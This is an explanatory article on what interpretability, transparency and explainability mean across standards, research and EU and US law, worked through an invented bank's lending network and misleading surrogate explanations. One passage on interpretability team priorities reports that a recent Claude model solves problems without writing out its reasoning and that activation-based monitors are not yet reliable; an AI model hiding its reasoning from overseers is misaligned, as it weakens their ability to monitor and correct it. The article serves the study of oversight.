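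They then had AI agents experiment on units and write short descriptions of them. Given only a unit's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the unit from random text with 95% accuracy. This test isn't very demanding. One unit mostly responds to Colorado, with a rare second role involving tornadoes, and the description "Colorado" alone would probably separate most of its passages from random ones.

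In a harder test, the researchers ablated a unit and replaced its activations with values that a model had predicted from the unit's description. For strong activations, the predictions repaired 73% of the damage that the researchers considered repairable. This is impressive for a short text, but it measures how well the descriptions capture single units. It doesn't mean that researchers can explain 73% of what the model does, since a behaviour may depend on how thousands of units work together.

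Nick Cammarata, also at Goodfire, argues more generally in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that units mostly group related things. For example, a unit that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself" during training. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the units in another Qwen model have one main function, counting strong positive and strong negative activations separately, and that 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of a model's units interpretable.

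Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job. If the hypothesis is right, researchers could study a network directly and avoid the errors that autoencoders introduce, though they would still have to work out how the units combine. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and its title suggests that not everyone accepts the research.

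### Partial circuits and rival explanations

Barez and colleagues note that components outside a circuit can handle unusual cases, so a circuit that explains most of a behaviour may miss important exceptions. In the lending network, the ten units might account for how the network treats ordinary postcodes, while other units handle new housing estates that appear in few past records. An auditor who examined only the ten units would miss any discrimination against applicants from those estates.

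Networks can also compensate when a researcher disables a component. This effect, called *self-repair*, can hide what the component did. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team lists it among the reasons complete explanations still seem far off (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). Barez and colleagues also complain that many papers show carefully chosen cases and leave out failures, which may make methods look better than they are.

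A more basic problem is that several explanations can fit the same behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily* faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. Suppose one program subtracts twice the debt from the income, while another looks up the answer in a table. Both could match the lending network's outputs perfectly, but at most one could describe how the network computes them.

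Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network has one ideal explanation, contained in its own computations. But they accept that the best explanation for a particular person depends on that person's existing concepts and goals, and that people can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". These claims are compatible if a network has one computation that people can summarise in different ways. A researcher who gets different sets of features from two training runs still has to decide which summary to trust, if either.

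### Long outputs

These methods work best on short tasks with one clear answer. A language model produces text one token at a time and runs the whole network for each token. Explaining a 1,000-token answer would require about 1,000 attribution graphs and some account of how each token affected the later ones.

This is harder for AI agents, which may write a long chain of reasoning, search the web, run a program and then react to the results. Nanda and colleagues say that most existing techniques do not handle such behaviour well, although it matters most for safety. Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, part of the difficulty is scope, because a model-level explanation ends at the probabilities for the next token and does not cover the search tool.

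### Where the field stands in late 2026

Two of the leading teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal, because they were disappointed by how little progress they and others had made. The team now prefers research that helps with a specific safety problem and can be tested on a measurable task, and it tries the simplest method first.

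Nanda and colleagues' experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. They spent much of 2024 on them and improved their scores on the standard measures, but found it hard to say how much a smaller reconstruction error mattered. Results on practical tasks were often poor. For instance, they had expected classifiers based on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The autoencoders were still useful for finding things inside a model that nobody had thought to look for. Nanda and colleagues don't want other researchers to stop trying to reverse-engineer networks, which they call "one bet among several".

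A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). Lindsey wrote that the team had historically aimed to fully understand networks' mechanisms, but over the previous year had moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.

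This is partly because developers rely heavily on reading what models write, including their reasoning, and that text may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers also need to investigate real incidents of misbehaviour, and want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

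The newer tools mostly turn activations into words. One, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation in the middle of the network makes the model more likely to produce later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) described an improved version that more reliably found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they presented the result as preliminary. According to Barez and colleagues, the original lens works best in the middle layers and shows only single tokens. If a long word such as "photoperiodism" is split into several tokens and the lens shows only "photo", a researcher can't tell which concept the model has represented.

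*Natural language autoencoders* describe activations in whole sentences. One language model writes the description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the descriptions became more informative during training, and Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

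But this training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful. A description could contain enough information to rebuild the activation and still mislead a reader. Barez and colleagues describe a related problem with other tools that put activations into words. These tools can reconstruct the original prompt and then guess a plausible description from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods. Lindsey says Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

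Much of this work is mechanistic only in the broad technical sense. A sentence that describes an activation can reveal information inside the model without tracing how that information leads to the output. Nanda and colleagues say that their broader approach is not really mechanistic interpretability and that the label doesn't matter to them. But when a developer reports that "interpretability" methods found no problem, the label doesn't tell readers whether the developer traced a mechanism or read descriptions of activations.

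Goodfire's optimism may be compatible with the decisions at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Goodfire's evidence is mainly about whether people can understand the parts of a network, while the other teams doubt that anyone will soon have a complete account of the whole. Researchers can often say what a unit or feature responds to, and sometimes how a network produces one short answer, but they can't yet explain everything a large model does.

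### Who can use these explanations?

Researchers write mechanistic explanations mostly for one another. Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation that interpretability specialists understand may be opaque to experts in the field where the model is used. Like Doshi-Velez and Kim, they suggest testing whether an explanation helps people predict the model's behaviour. If the people tested are interpretability researchers, the result is weak evidence that the explanation would help loan officers, for example. Because TS 6254 refers to a "given human audience", it would require separate evidence for each group.

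The standards are also about whole systems. A bank's lending system includes the network, the minimum score for a loan, the rule that sends unusual applications to a loan officer, and the letter that the applicant receives. The patching experiment explains part of a score, but it can't explain why the officer upheld the refusal. ISO/IEC 12792 also lists information for disclosure, such as the system's intended purposes and where its data came from, and the experiment supplies little of it.

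The applicant would have no use for the ten activations, but the experiment could still help if somebody at the bank explained the result in plain words, such as "Your postcode lowered your score". In TS 6254's terms, that sentence gives a rationale, because the postcode did affect the decision.

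## Can one system pass under one definition and fail under another?

An invented bank decides who gets a loan with a *scorecard*, a formula that adds up points:

score = 300 + 10 × (years in current job) + 20 × (monthly income in thousands of euros) − 40 × (missed payments)

The bank approves anyone who scores 350 or more. One applicant has spent 4 years in the same job, earns €3,000 a month and has missed 2 payments on earlier loans. Their score is 300 + 40 + 60 − 80 = 320, so the bank refuses them. With 1 missed payment they would have scored 360 and got the loan.

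The imaginary bank uses a common method. Lipton cites a 2011 report in which the American credit-scoring company FICO gave interpretability as a reason for training its models with logistic regression. Like the bank's method, logistic regression adds up weighted facts about a person, which in FICO's models included the number of late payments.

Even with a formula this simple, the bank can choose which reason to give. The applicant was 30 points short. One fewer missed payment would have closed the gap, but so would three more years in the job or another €1,500 a month. All three reasons are true, and each gives a rationale in TS 6254's sense because it names something that affected the score.

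### Four systems, seven questions

Suppose the bank could use any of four systems:

- A *published scorecard*. The bank prints the formula and the cut-off on every application form, but tells people nothing else about the system.
- A *secret scorecard*. The formula is the same, but applicants learn only whether they got the loan.
- A *documented network*. Outsiders can reach this neural network only through an interface that takes in an application and returns a score and a decision. The bank has fully documented its purpose, training data, test results and known failures, and sends every applicant a plain summary.
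- An *open network*. Anyone can download the weights of this neural network, but it has no documentation.

Where a definition depends on the audience, the grades below are from the applicant's point of view. "Probably" marks a grade that a reasonable person could dispute. For the two kinds of box, "yes" counts against the system.

| Question | Published scorecard | Secret scorecard | Documented network | Open network |
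|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent (ISO/IEC sense)? | Probably yes | No | Yes | Probably no |
| Explainable (TS 6254 sense)? | Yes | No | Probably no | Probably no |
| Closed box? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Opaque box? | No | Probably no | Yes | Yes |
| Transparent (IEEE 7001 sense)? | Yes | No | Probably yes | Probably no |
| Transparent (research sense)? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Does anyone understand the mechanism? | Probably yes | Probably yes | No | No |

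Only the published scorecard does well under every definition. The secret scorecard is transparent in the research sense but not in the ISO/IEC sense, and the documented network is the reverse. A researcher and a standards expert could therefore each recommend one of these two systems as transparent and reject the other's choice.

### Why some of the grades are disputable

The published scorecard gets only a "probably" for ISO/IEC transparency because a formula leaves out a lot of information. For example, this bank hasn't disclosed how often the scorecard rejects people who would have repaid, or why it deducts 40 points for a missed payment. An applicant may not need to know this, but an auditor would, so for an auditor the grade would probably be "no".

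The secret scorecard fails because the bank tells applicants nothing about it. CEN-CENELEC accept that a developer may withhold proprietary code, so the bank could probably pass by disclosing the scorecard's purpose, inputs, error rates and weaknesses while keeping the point values secret. The bank may also have a decent reason for secrecy. Lipton describes how people can improve their credit ratings by asking for higher credit limits and spending as before, which improves their debt ratio but doesn't make them more able to repay.

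The open network's weights count as information about the system, and ISO/IEC 12792 lists "access to internal elements", but only as one of dozens of items. CEN-CENELEC also suggest that developers who release general-purpose models as open source consider documenting recommended and precluded uses, which implies that releasing the model is not enough for transparency.

The secret scorecard is explainable to a loan officer who has the formula, but not to the applicant. Documentation alone doesn't make the documented network explainable under TS 6254, so the bank would still have to help people comprehend the reasons for the network's behaviour. It could do this without giving anyone access to the network's insides, because ISO/IEC count any data returned with a decision as output, including data that explain the decision. A closed system can therefore give reasons when it refuses an application.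 Specialists could also explain the open network from its weights, but the applicant doesn't benefit until someone does.

On the most natural reading, the secret scorecard isn't an opaque box, because the formula sets out the bank's criteria intelligibly whether or not outsiders can see it. A note in ISO/IEC TS 6254 makes this slightly less certain by describing intrinsic interpretability as "not limited to access only", which could mean that access is part of it. The scorecard would then be opaque to outsiders. But this reading would blur the distinction the drafters evidently wanted to keep between the two kinds of box.

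An outsider who experimented with the systems would soon notice that distinction. Suppose the secret scorecard had an interface that returned scores, and the outsider guessed that it simply added points. They could submit an application with zeros everywhere, then one with an extra year, one with an extra thousand euros and one with a missed payment. The scores would be 300, 310, 320 and 260, from which they could work out the whole formula. A few more applications would confirm the guess. Four applications to the documented network would also return four scores, but the differences between them might not hold for other applicants.

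If the interface returned only decisions, the outsider could still work out the rule with more attempts. The scorecard approves an applicant whenever

years + 2 × income − 4 × missed payments ≥ 5

with income in thousands of euros. The outsider could not recover the points, though. A scorecard with a base of 150, a cut-off of 175 and half the points for everything else would make exactly the same decisions. This hardly matters for a scorecard, since the two versions are the same rule on different scales, but two neural networks that make the same decisions can differ in much more than scale.

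IEEE 7001 requires honest, meaningful information about causes, and it grades transparency separately for each group. Applicants get a summary of how the documented network generally behaves, which is roughly what the lowest level for users requires. For certification agencies, Winfield and colleagues describe the lowest level as documents that show how the developer verified and validated the system, and the bank has these documents. Higher levels may require the source code and everything needed to repeat the tests, which an interface doesn't provide. The answer "probably yes" therefore applies only to the lower levels.

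The open network's weights are accurate and relevant to what causes its outputs, but they mean nothing to an applicant. Whether the network passes for experts is less clear, because the drafters did not settle whether being able to inspect every part is enough.

Both networks fail under the research definition, which is Lipton's, but the open network might pass under the looser wording in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*.

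The scorecard's formula is its mechanism, so nobody needs to research it. The grade is only "probably yes" because Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the study of neural networks, so the question might not apply. They also borrow three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr, which help show what people don't understand about the open network. The levels are the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation. Anyone who downloads the weights can repeat every multiplication, so people know practically everything about the implementation, but they don't know the algorithm.

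### A refusal with the wrong reason

Now suppose the bank uses the documented network, again with a cut-off of 350, and the applicant lives in the city's harbour district. The network gives the applicant 310 points. The bank refuses the loan and sends a notice: "We refused your application because you have missed two payments." Under the bank's written lending policy, two missed payments are enough to refuse a loan.

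An engineer then changes one fact at a time and runs the application again.

| Application | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 310 | Refuse |
| No missed payments, same postcode | 310 | Refuse |
| Two missed payments, postcode outside the harbour district | 380 | Approve |

The missed payments made no difference to this applicant's score, and the postcode cost them 70 points.

The notice gives a justification in TS 6254's sense. In the earlier low-income example, it was unclear whose criteria determined what was sufficient for a refusal. Here the bank has a written policy, which seems to be enough, because ISO/IEC's note on justifications counts against insisting on the network's own criteria instead. Under those criteria, two missed payments would be insufficient, as the approval in the last row shows.

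The notice does not give a rationale, because the missed payments had no effect on the decision process.

A rationale needs to identify only one cause that had an effect, which is a low standard. Suppose the version without missed payments had scored 318 instead of 310. The missed payments would then have lowered the applicant's score by 8 points. The network would have refused the applicant anyway, but the missed payments would have affected the decision process, so on a literal reading of the definition, the same notice would count as a rationale. It would still omit the postcode, which lowered the score by almost nine times as much. An auditor who asks the bank for rationales should therefore also ask for the most important ones.

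### How the definitions judge the notice

Under TS 6254, the notice is an explanation and could support a claim that the system is explainable, because a justification is enough for both. ISO/IEC also recognise that people who use an AI system often want to justify their own actions to others. For example, the notice is useful to a loan officer who has to defend the refusal to a customer.

The notice fails under the older terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989. Its definition, as Orange's *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems* repeats it, says that the factors must influence the results, and the missed payments did not influence this one. A bank that claims explainability "as defined by ISO/IEC" could therefore be right or wrong about this notice, depending on which document it means.

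The notice has little effect on the grade for ISO/IEC transparency. The bank's documentation is still complete and accurate, and may well list the postcode among the network's inputs. The definition concerns information about the system, and the applicant has received plenty of it, although one could argue that a misleading notice isn't "appropriate" information. The notice also doesn't affect whether the network is a closed or an opaque box.

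The notice fails under IEEE 7001 because it is not honest and does not describe a cause of the decision. More careful wording would not change this. The bank could write, "Our records show two missed payments, which our policy treats as sufficient grounds for refusal." This is true, but Winfield and colleagues also exclude deceptive information, and most applicants would take the sentence to mean that the bank refused them because of the missed payments.

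In Lipton's terms, the notice is a post-hoc explanation and does not affect whether the network is transparent. Lipton warns that developers who optimise such explanations to satisfy people may, intentionally or not, produce plausible but misleading ones. He compares this with hiring and college admissions, where institutions have attributed decisions to virtues such as "leadership", and these explanations often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

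The false reason may harm the applicant more than no reason would. Suppose they discover that one missed payment was another lender's mistake and spend months getting it removed from their record, but the network refuses them again when they reapply. Lipton argues that for people to contest automated decisions, explanations must make claims that can be shown to be false, and there must be a way to change the decision when they are. Correcting the record did not change the decision for this applicant. So where the law requires a bank to give reasons for refusing credit, it matters whether a justification is enough.

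An honest notice would have read, "We refused your application because of your postcode." That gives a rationale and would be acceptable under IEEE 7001, but it isn't a mechanistic explanation. The engineer's test shows that the postcode changed the score, without showing how the network used it. The network might treat the harbour district as a sign of low property values, or it might have largely memorised the district's past refusals.

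### What a 92% match does and doesn't establish

To defend its notice, the bank might have an analyst compare the network's decisions with those of the old scorecard on 100 recent applications. The decisions match on 92. The analyst concludes that the scorecard explains the network, and points out that the two missed payments take 80 points off this applicant's scorecard total.

The analyst's scorecard is a *surrogate*, a simple model that stands in for a complicated one. *Fairwashing* (2019) calls the share of cases in which the two models' decisions match, here 92%, the surrogate's *fidelity*. The figure looks less impressive once the analyst separates the applicants by district.

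| | Harbour district | Elsewhere | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Approved by the network | 4 | 64 | 68 |
| Approved by the scorecard | 12 | 64 | 76 |
| Matching decisions | 12 | 80 | 92 |

A surrogate that approved everybody would already match the network on 68 of the 100 applicants. The scorecard's eight disagreements with the network are all in the harbour district, where it matches the network only 60% of the time. It matches perfectly elsewhere, so it is a poor match only for the applicants who have reason to complain about their postcode. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) suggests looking for low fidelity on particular subgroups as a possible way to detect misleading surrogates.

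The scorecard also makes the network look much fairer than it is. The network approves 20% of applicants from the harbour district and 80% of the others, a gap of 60 percentage points. The scorecard approves 60% and 80%, a gap of 20 points. *Fairwashing* uses its title word for this combination of high fidelity and a much smaller gap than the original model has. An analyst who looked only at the 92% could make this mistake in good faith.

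The surrogate with the highest fidelity can still miss the true cause of a decision. A cruder rule that refuses everyone from the harbour district and approves everyone else matches the network on 16 applicants from the district and 64 from elsewhere, or 80 out of 100. An analyst who chose by fidelity would discard this rule, even though it identifies the true cause of our applicant's refusal and the scorecard doesn't.

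Applying the measure in *Fairwashing* to this applicant alone doesn't help either. For a single decision, it is 1 if the surrogate gives the same answer as the network and 0 if it doesn't. The scorecard and the network both refuse the applicant, so the score is 1. They do so for different reasons, which the measure can't detect because it compares only answers.

The difference appears when somebody changes the application. If the applicant had no missed payments, the scorecard would give 400 points and approve the loan, but the network would still refuse it. If the postcode were elsewhere in the city, the scorecard would still give 320 points and refuse the loan, but the network would approve it. The 100 applications couldn't reveal the second disagreement because none of the 80 from elsewhere resembled this one. A larger sample would probably have included some that did.

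But testing the surrogate on more applications would not be enough, even if it matched the model's decisions on all of them. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* reports that surrogates built to make one black box look fair can also have high fidelity to other black boxes. If one surrogate fits several models that work differently, a good fit can't show how any of them works.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. The scorecard is 92% behaviourally faithful on this sample. For explanatory faithfulness, its intermediate steps would also have to match the network's. The scorecard assigns 40 points for the job, 60 for income and −80 for missed payments, and nobody has shown that any activation in the network corresponds to these amounts. In the engineer's test, removing the missed payments left this applicant's score unchanged, so for this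 applicant the network has no counterpart to the −80.

In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, one condition for a mechanistic explanation is that it yields testable predictions. The scorecard meets this condition, but both predictions the engineer tested were wrong. Even if every prediction were right, the scorecard would still not describe anything inside the network.

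To learn the mechanism, the engineer would have to look inside the network. Suppose they suspect that a group of units represents "lives in the harbour district". Ayonrinde and Jaburi take three tests for such claims from the philosophical literature:

1. *Information.* The units' activations must correlate with the district, so that the engineer could predict from them where an applicant lives.
2. *Use.* The network must rely on that information. If the engineer removes it from the activations, the network should do its task less well.
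3. *Misrepresentation.* It must be possible for the units to be wrong. If the engineer copies in activations from a harbour applicant, the network should become more likely to treat someone from another district as living there.

A surrogate can't pass or fail any of these tests, because the tests concern the network's activations and the analyst has looked only at its decisions. Passing all three still wouldn't show the engineer how the network gets from the district to a lower score.

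Outsiders can't run the tests on the documented network, because its interface returns only scores and decisions. They would have to trust the bank's engineers or persuade the bank to give them access. Anyone with the skill and enough computing power could run the tests on the open network, although it did worse than the documented one on both the ISO/IEC and the IEEE definitions of transparency.

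## What do laws require when they use these words?

In the European Union, a bank's lending network counts as a *high-risk* system under the AI Act because Annex III lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness. The Act divides duties between the *provider*, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, who uses it. If the bank buys the network, the supplier is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own network is both provider and deployer.

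The Act's list of definitions doesn't include transparency, explainability or interpretability. Recital 27 comes closest to defining transparency. It is part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the articles but creates no duties itself. Its description, taken from the EU expert group's ethics guidelines, is that transparency means developing and using AI systems in a way that allows "appropriate traceability and explainability", making people aware when they are dealing with an AI system, and informing deployers of what the system can and can't do and affected people of their rights.

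This definition is broader than the ISO/IEC one because it includes explainability. But the recital doesn't define explainability, and the word "appropriate" leaves open how much is required. The binding duties are in the articles, and what they provide varies by recipient.

| Provision | Who has the duty | Who benefits | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Authorities | Technical documentation, including the system's general logic and main design choices |
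| Article 13 | Provider | Deployers | A system whose output they can interpret, with instructions for use |
| Article 14 | Mainly the provider | People who oversee the system | The means to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it |
| Article 26(11) | Deployer | People subject to decisions | Notice that a high-risk system is involved |
| Article 50 | Provider or deployer of certain systems | People who meet a chatbot or AI-generated content | Notice that AI is involved |
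| Article 86 | Deployer | People whom a decision harms | An explanation of the decision |

### Article 13: interpreting the output

Under Article 13, providers must design a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. This requirement is about interpreting the output, not the model. If the network gives an application 310 points, a loan officer needs to know that the cut-off is 350, how often people with similar scores fail to repay, and for which applicants the score is unreliable. They don't need to know how the network arrived at 310. This kind of interpretation is close to what NIST calls interpretability, but very different from what Lipton calls transparency.

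But the duty concerns the system's design, so a good manual may not always be enough. If a system only marked some applications as "unusual", a loan officer could do little with the result without knowing what was unusual about them. The provider might then have to design the system to output reasons, so that deployers could use its output appropriately.

Article 13 also requires the instructions for use to include, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities and characteristics "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output". Read literally, this clause requires providers to describe whatever explanation features a system has, and a provider whose system has none would have nothing to describe. People sometimes cite the clause as a duty to build explainable systems. One could read "where applicable" more strictly, as covering every system whose deployers would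 need an explanation, but the provider would still only have to give information about the capability, not build it.

The instructions must also be correct. A supplier could fail this requirement by attaching a tool such as LIME and describing its results as "the reasons for the decision", because those results describe a model that imitates the network rather than the network itself.

### Article 14: overseeing the system

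Article 14 goes further, because people who oversee a system need grounds for disagreeing with it. The provider must enable them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

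A loan officer who sees only "310" can hardly tell that the applicant's postcode lowered the score by 70 points. So Article 14 probably gives the best argument in the Act for explaining individual outputs to the people who use them. But the bank could support its officers in other ways, such as warning them that scores are unreliable for districts with few past loans and having them review those applications by hand. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account, and only those that are "available". If no reliable tool exists for a certain kind of network, the article doesn't obviously forbid that kind of network.

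### Article 86: explaining a decision

The refused applicant's right comes from Article 86, since Articles 13 and 14 give applicants nothing directly. For most Annex III systems, Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer bases on the system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

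The explanation is therefore about the bank's decision, and covers the network only to the extent that it played a role. For the applicant from the harbour district, the bank might write that the network scored the application, that anyone scoring below 350 is refused, and that no loan officer looked at the application. This explains the system's role quite well but doesn't mention the postcode. The article doesn't specify whether an input that changed the result is a "main element" of the decision. It probably should count as one, because according to recital 171 the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and an applicant who doesn't know about the postcode can't challenge its use.

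The bank may be unable to say more even if it wants to. Article 13 ties the required level of transparency to the duties in Section 3 of the same chapter, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. A supplier could therefore argue that it must give the bank enough information to operate the network, but not the reasons for each refusal. A bank buying a lending system would benefit from settling this in the contract.

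### When these duties apply

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, which include lending, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

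The starting date for Article 86 is less clear. The article is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, which suggests that it follows the Act's general starting date, still 2 August 2026. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for Annex III systems start only in December 2027. An applicant who relied on Article 86 before then would probably face the objection that the right does not apply yet.

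Under the Act's transitional rule, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin generally comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that introduced its network in mid-2027 and did not significantly change its design afterward might never have to comply with Article 13.

Since August 2026, Article 50 has required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system. According to European Parliament Research, certain providers whose systems were already generating content before that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the article's paragraph on AI-generated content.

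### Does the Act mandate explainability?

Many summaries claim that Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires explanations. *Transparency requirements for high-risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from the German electrical engineering association VDE, quotes the article's first sentence accurately but concludes that the article works by "requiring clear explanations". Article 13 requires clear *information* in the instructions for use. The word "explanations" comes from Article 86, which requires deployers to explain certain decisions to the people affected. The guide also takes a definition of transparency from an ISO/IEC report on software testing, "level of accessibility to the algorithm and data used", although Article 13 gives deployers no general right to see the algorithm or the data.

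VDE's guide to Article 14 likewise lists "prevention of automation bias" among the things that oversight must ensure, while the article requires only that people can remain aware of the bias. These changes are small, and readers would come to no harm by doing more than the law requires. But a supplier who read the guide might promise customers something that the Act doesn't require and the supplier's network can't do.

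No article of the Act requires *interpretable models* or otherwise restricts the type of model. The Act also contains nothing like Rudin's proposal that developers should first prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. A neural network with good instructions and trained overseers can comply. A three-line scorecard that anyone could understand would not comply if the supplier sold it without instructions.

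Under recital 72, deployers should be able to "understand how the AI system works". This more naturally means a general grasp of how the system operates than an understanding of the model's inner workings, which would be hard to provide for most large neural networks. The recital is still the best evidence for a stricter reading, but it can't add a duty that the articles lack, and they mention only the output, the system's capacities and its limitations.

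The Act mandates *explainability* in some cases. From December 2027, people harmed by certain decisions can demand an explanation, which the deployer can't give if nobody can find out what led to the decision. This right therefore requires some explainability in TS 6254's sense, for at least one audience. It covers only high-risk systems, and the Act has no general rule that a system must give reasons for every output.

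### "Meaningful information about the logic involved"

The applicant already has a stronger right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018. When a decision with legal or similarly significant effects is fully automated, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this was a right to an explanation. The EU Court of Justice answered that question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

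A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month, relying on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how the check worked. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not told the customer enough, but the authority responsible for enforcing the decision refused to act. A court in Vienna then asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose.

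The Court held that the customer had a right to an explanation. Even if the process is complex, the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data to obtain the result, so that the customer can understand which data it used and how. The description must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because an ordinary person couldn't follow either.

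Under this ruling, the legal right differs from both main senses of transparency. Publishing a network's weights discloses everything about its computation but doesn't satisfy the Court, and a company can comply without an interpretable model. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. For the harbour applicant, the bank could write: "With a postcode outside the harbour district, you would have scored 380 and we would have approved the loan." The engineer found this out by running the network twice, without having to read its weights.

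The notice that cited two missed payments would fail because of the word "actually". The missed payments may count as a justification under ISO/IEC TS 6254, but the network hadn't used them against this applicant. On this point the GDPR is closer to IEEE 7001 than to TS 6254.

A true statement about a changed application could still leave out the most important fact. If a much higher income would also have brought the harbour applicant to 350, the bank might prefer to mention only the income. The Court didn't discuss this case, but such an answer would probably fall short, because the applicant wouldn't learn that the bank used their postcode or how it did so.

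The Court also ruled that a company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude disclosure in advance whenever a trade secret is involved, as an Austrian provision generally did. A bank with a secret scorecard would therefore have to show its point values to the authority or court, which might let the bank withhold them from applicants.

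The right's main limit is that it covers only fully automated decisions. It may not apply if a loan officer makes a real decision with the score as one consideration. The Court had narrowed this exception in December 2023 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), where it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't require full automation, so it will matter most where a person is involved in the decision. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

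### Credit refusals in the United States

American law on credit refusals mostly does not use the three words. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them they can ask for those reasons. The rules apply whether the lender relies on a loan officer's judgement, a scorecard or a neural network.

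Under Regulation B, a lender can't just tell an applicant that they failed to meet its internal standards or that their score was too low. According to the official commentary, the lender's reasons must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored. It may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant won't see what that factor has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary suggests that giving more than about four reasons is unlikely to help.

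The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. An American applicant may therefore learn less about the logic of a decision than a European one, though American law is just as strict in requiring true reasons.

The commentary also describes ways to choose the reasons. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who just passed. The scorecard in the earlier example starts at 300 points and approves people at 350. Suppose those who just passed averaged 355.

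| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in current job | 40 | 45 | −5 |
| Monthly income | 60 | 50 | +10 |
| Missed payments | −80 | −40 | −40 |
| **Total, with the 300 starting points** | **320** | **355** | **−35** |

Under this method, the missed payments are the main reason for the refusal, and the short time in the job matters much less. Income doesn't count as a reason, although the applicant could have passed by earning another €1,500 a month. So the choice of method determines which of several true answers the lender should give.

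It works because a scorecard gives each factor its own points. With a neural network, the lender needs a post-hoc method such as SHAP to divide the score among the factors, and the list of reasons is only as accurate as that method. In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes Regulation B, warned lenders that they can't use a model too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. It added in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate them, which might be impossible for less interpretable models.

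A second circular, in September 2023, dealt with the bureau's sample form, which lists common reasons for refusal. A lender can't tick the closest reason if it isn't the real one. If the model's result depended on particular purchases, for example, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

The bureau can easily reverse guidance like this. In May 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice, so a lender should check the status of either circular before relying on it. But the circulars interpreted existing duties. The Act, the regulation and its commentary are separate from them, and applicants can sue under the Act themselves. Withdrawing the circulars would remove the bureau's explicit warning about complex models, but it wouldn't make the harbour notice lawful, because the notice left out the postcode, which was the principal reason.

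### How European standards are to fill in Article 13

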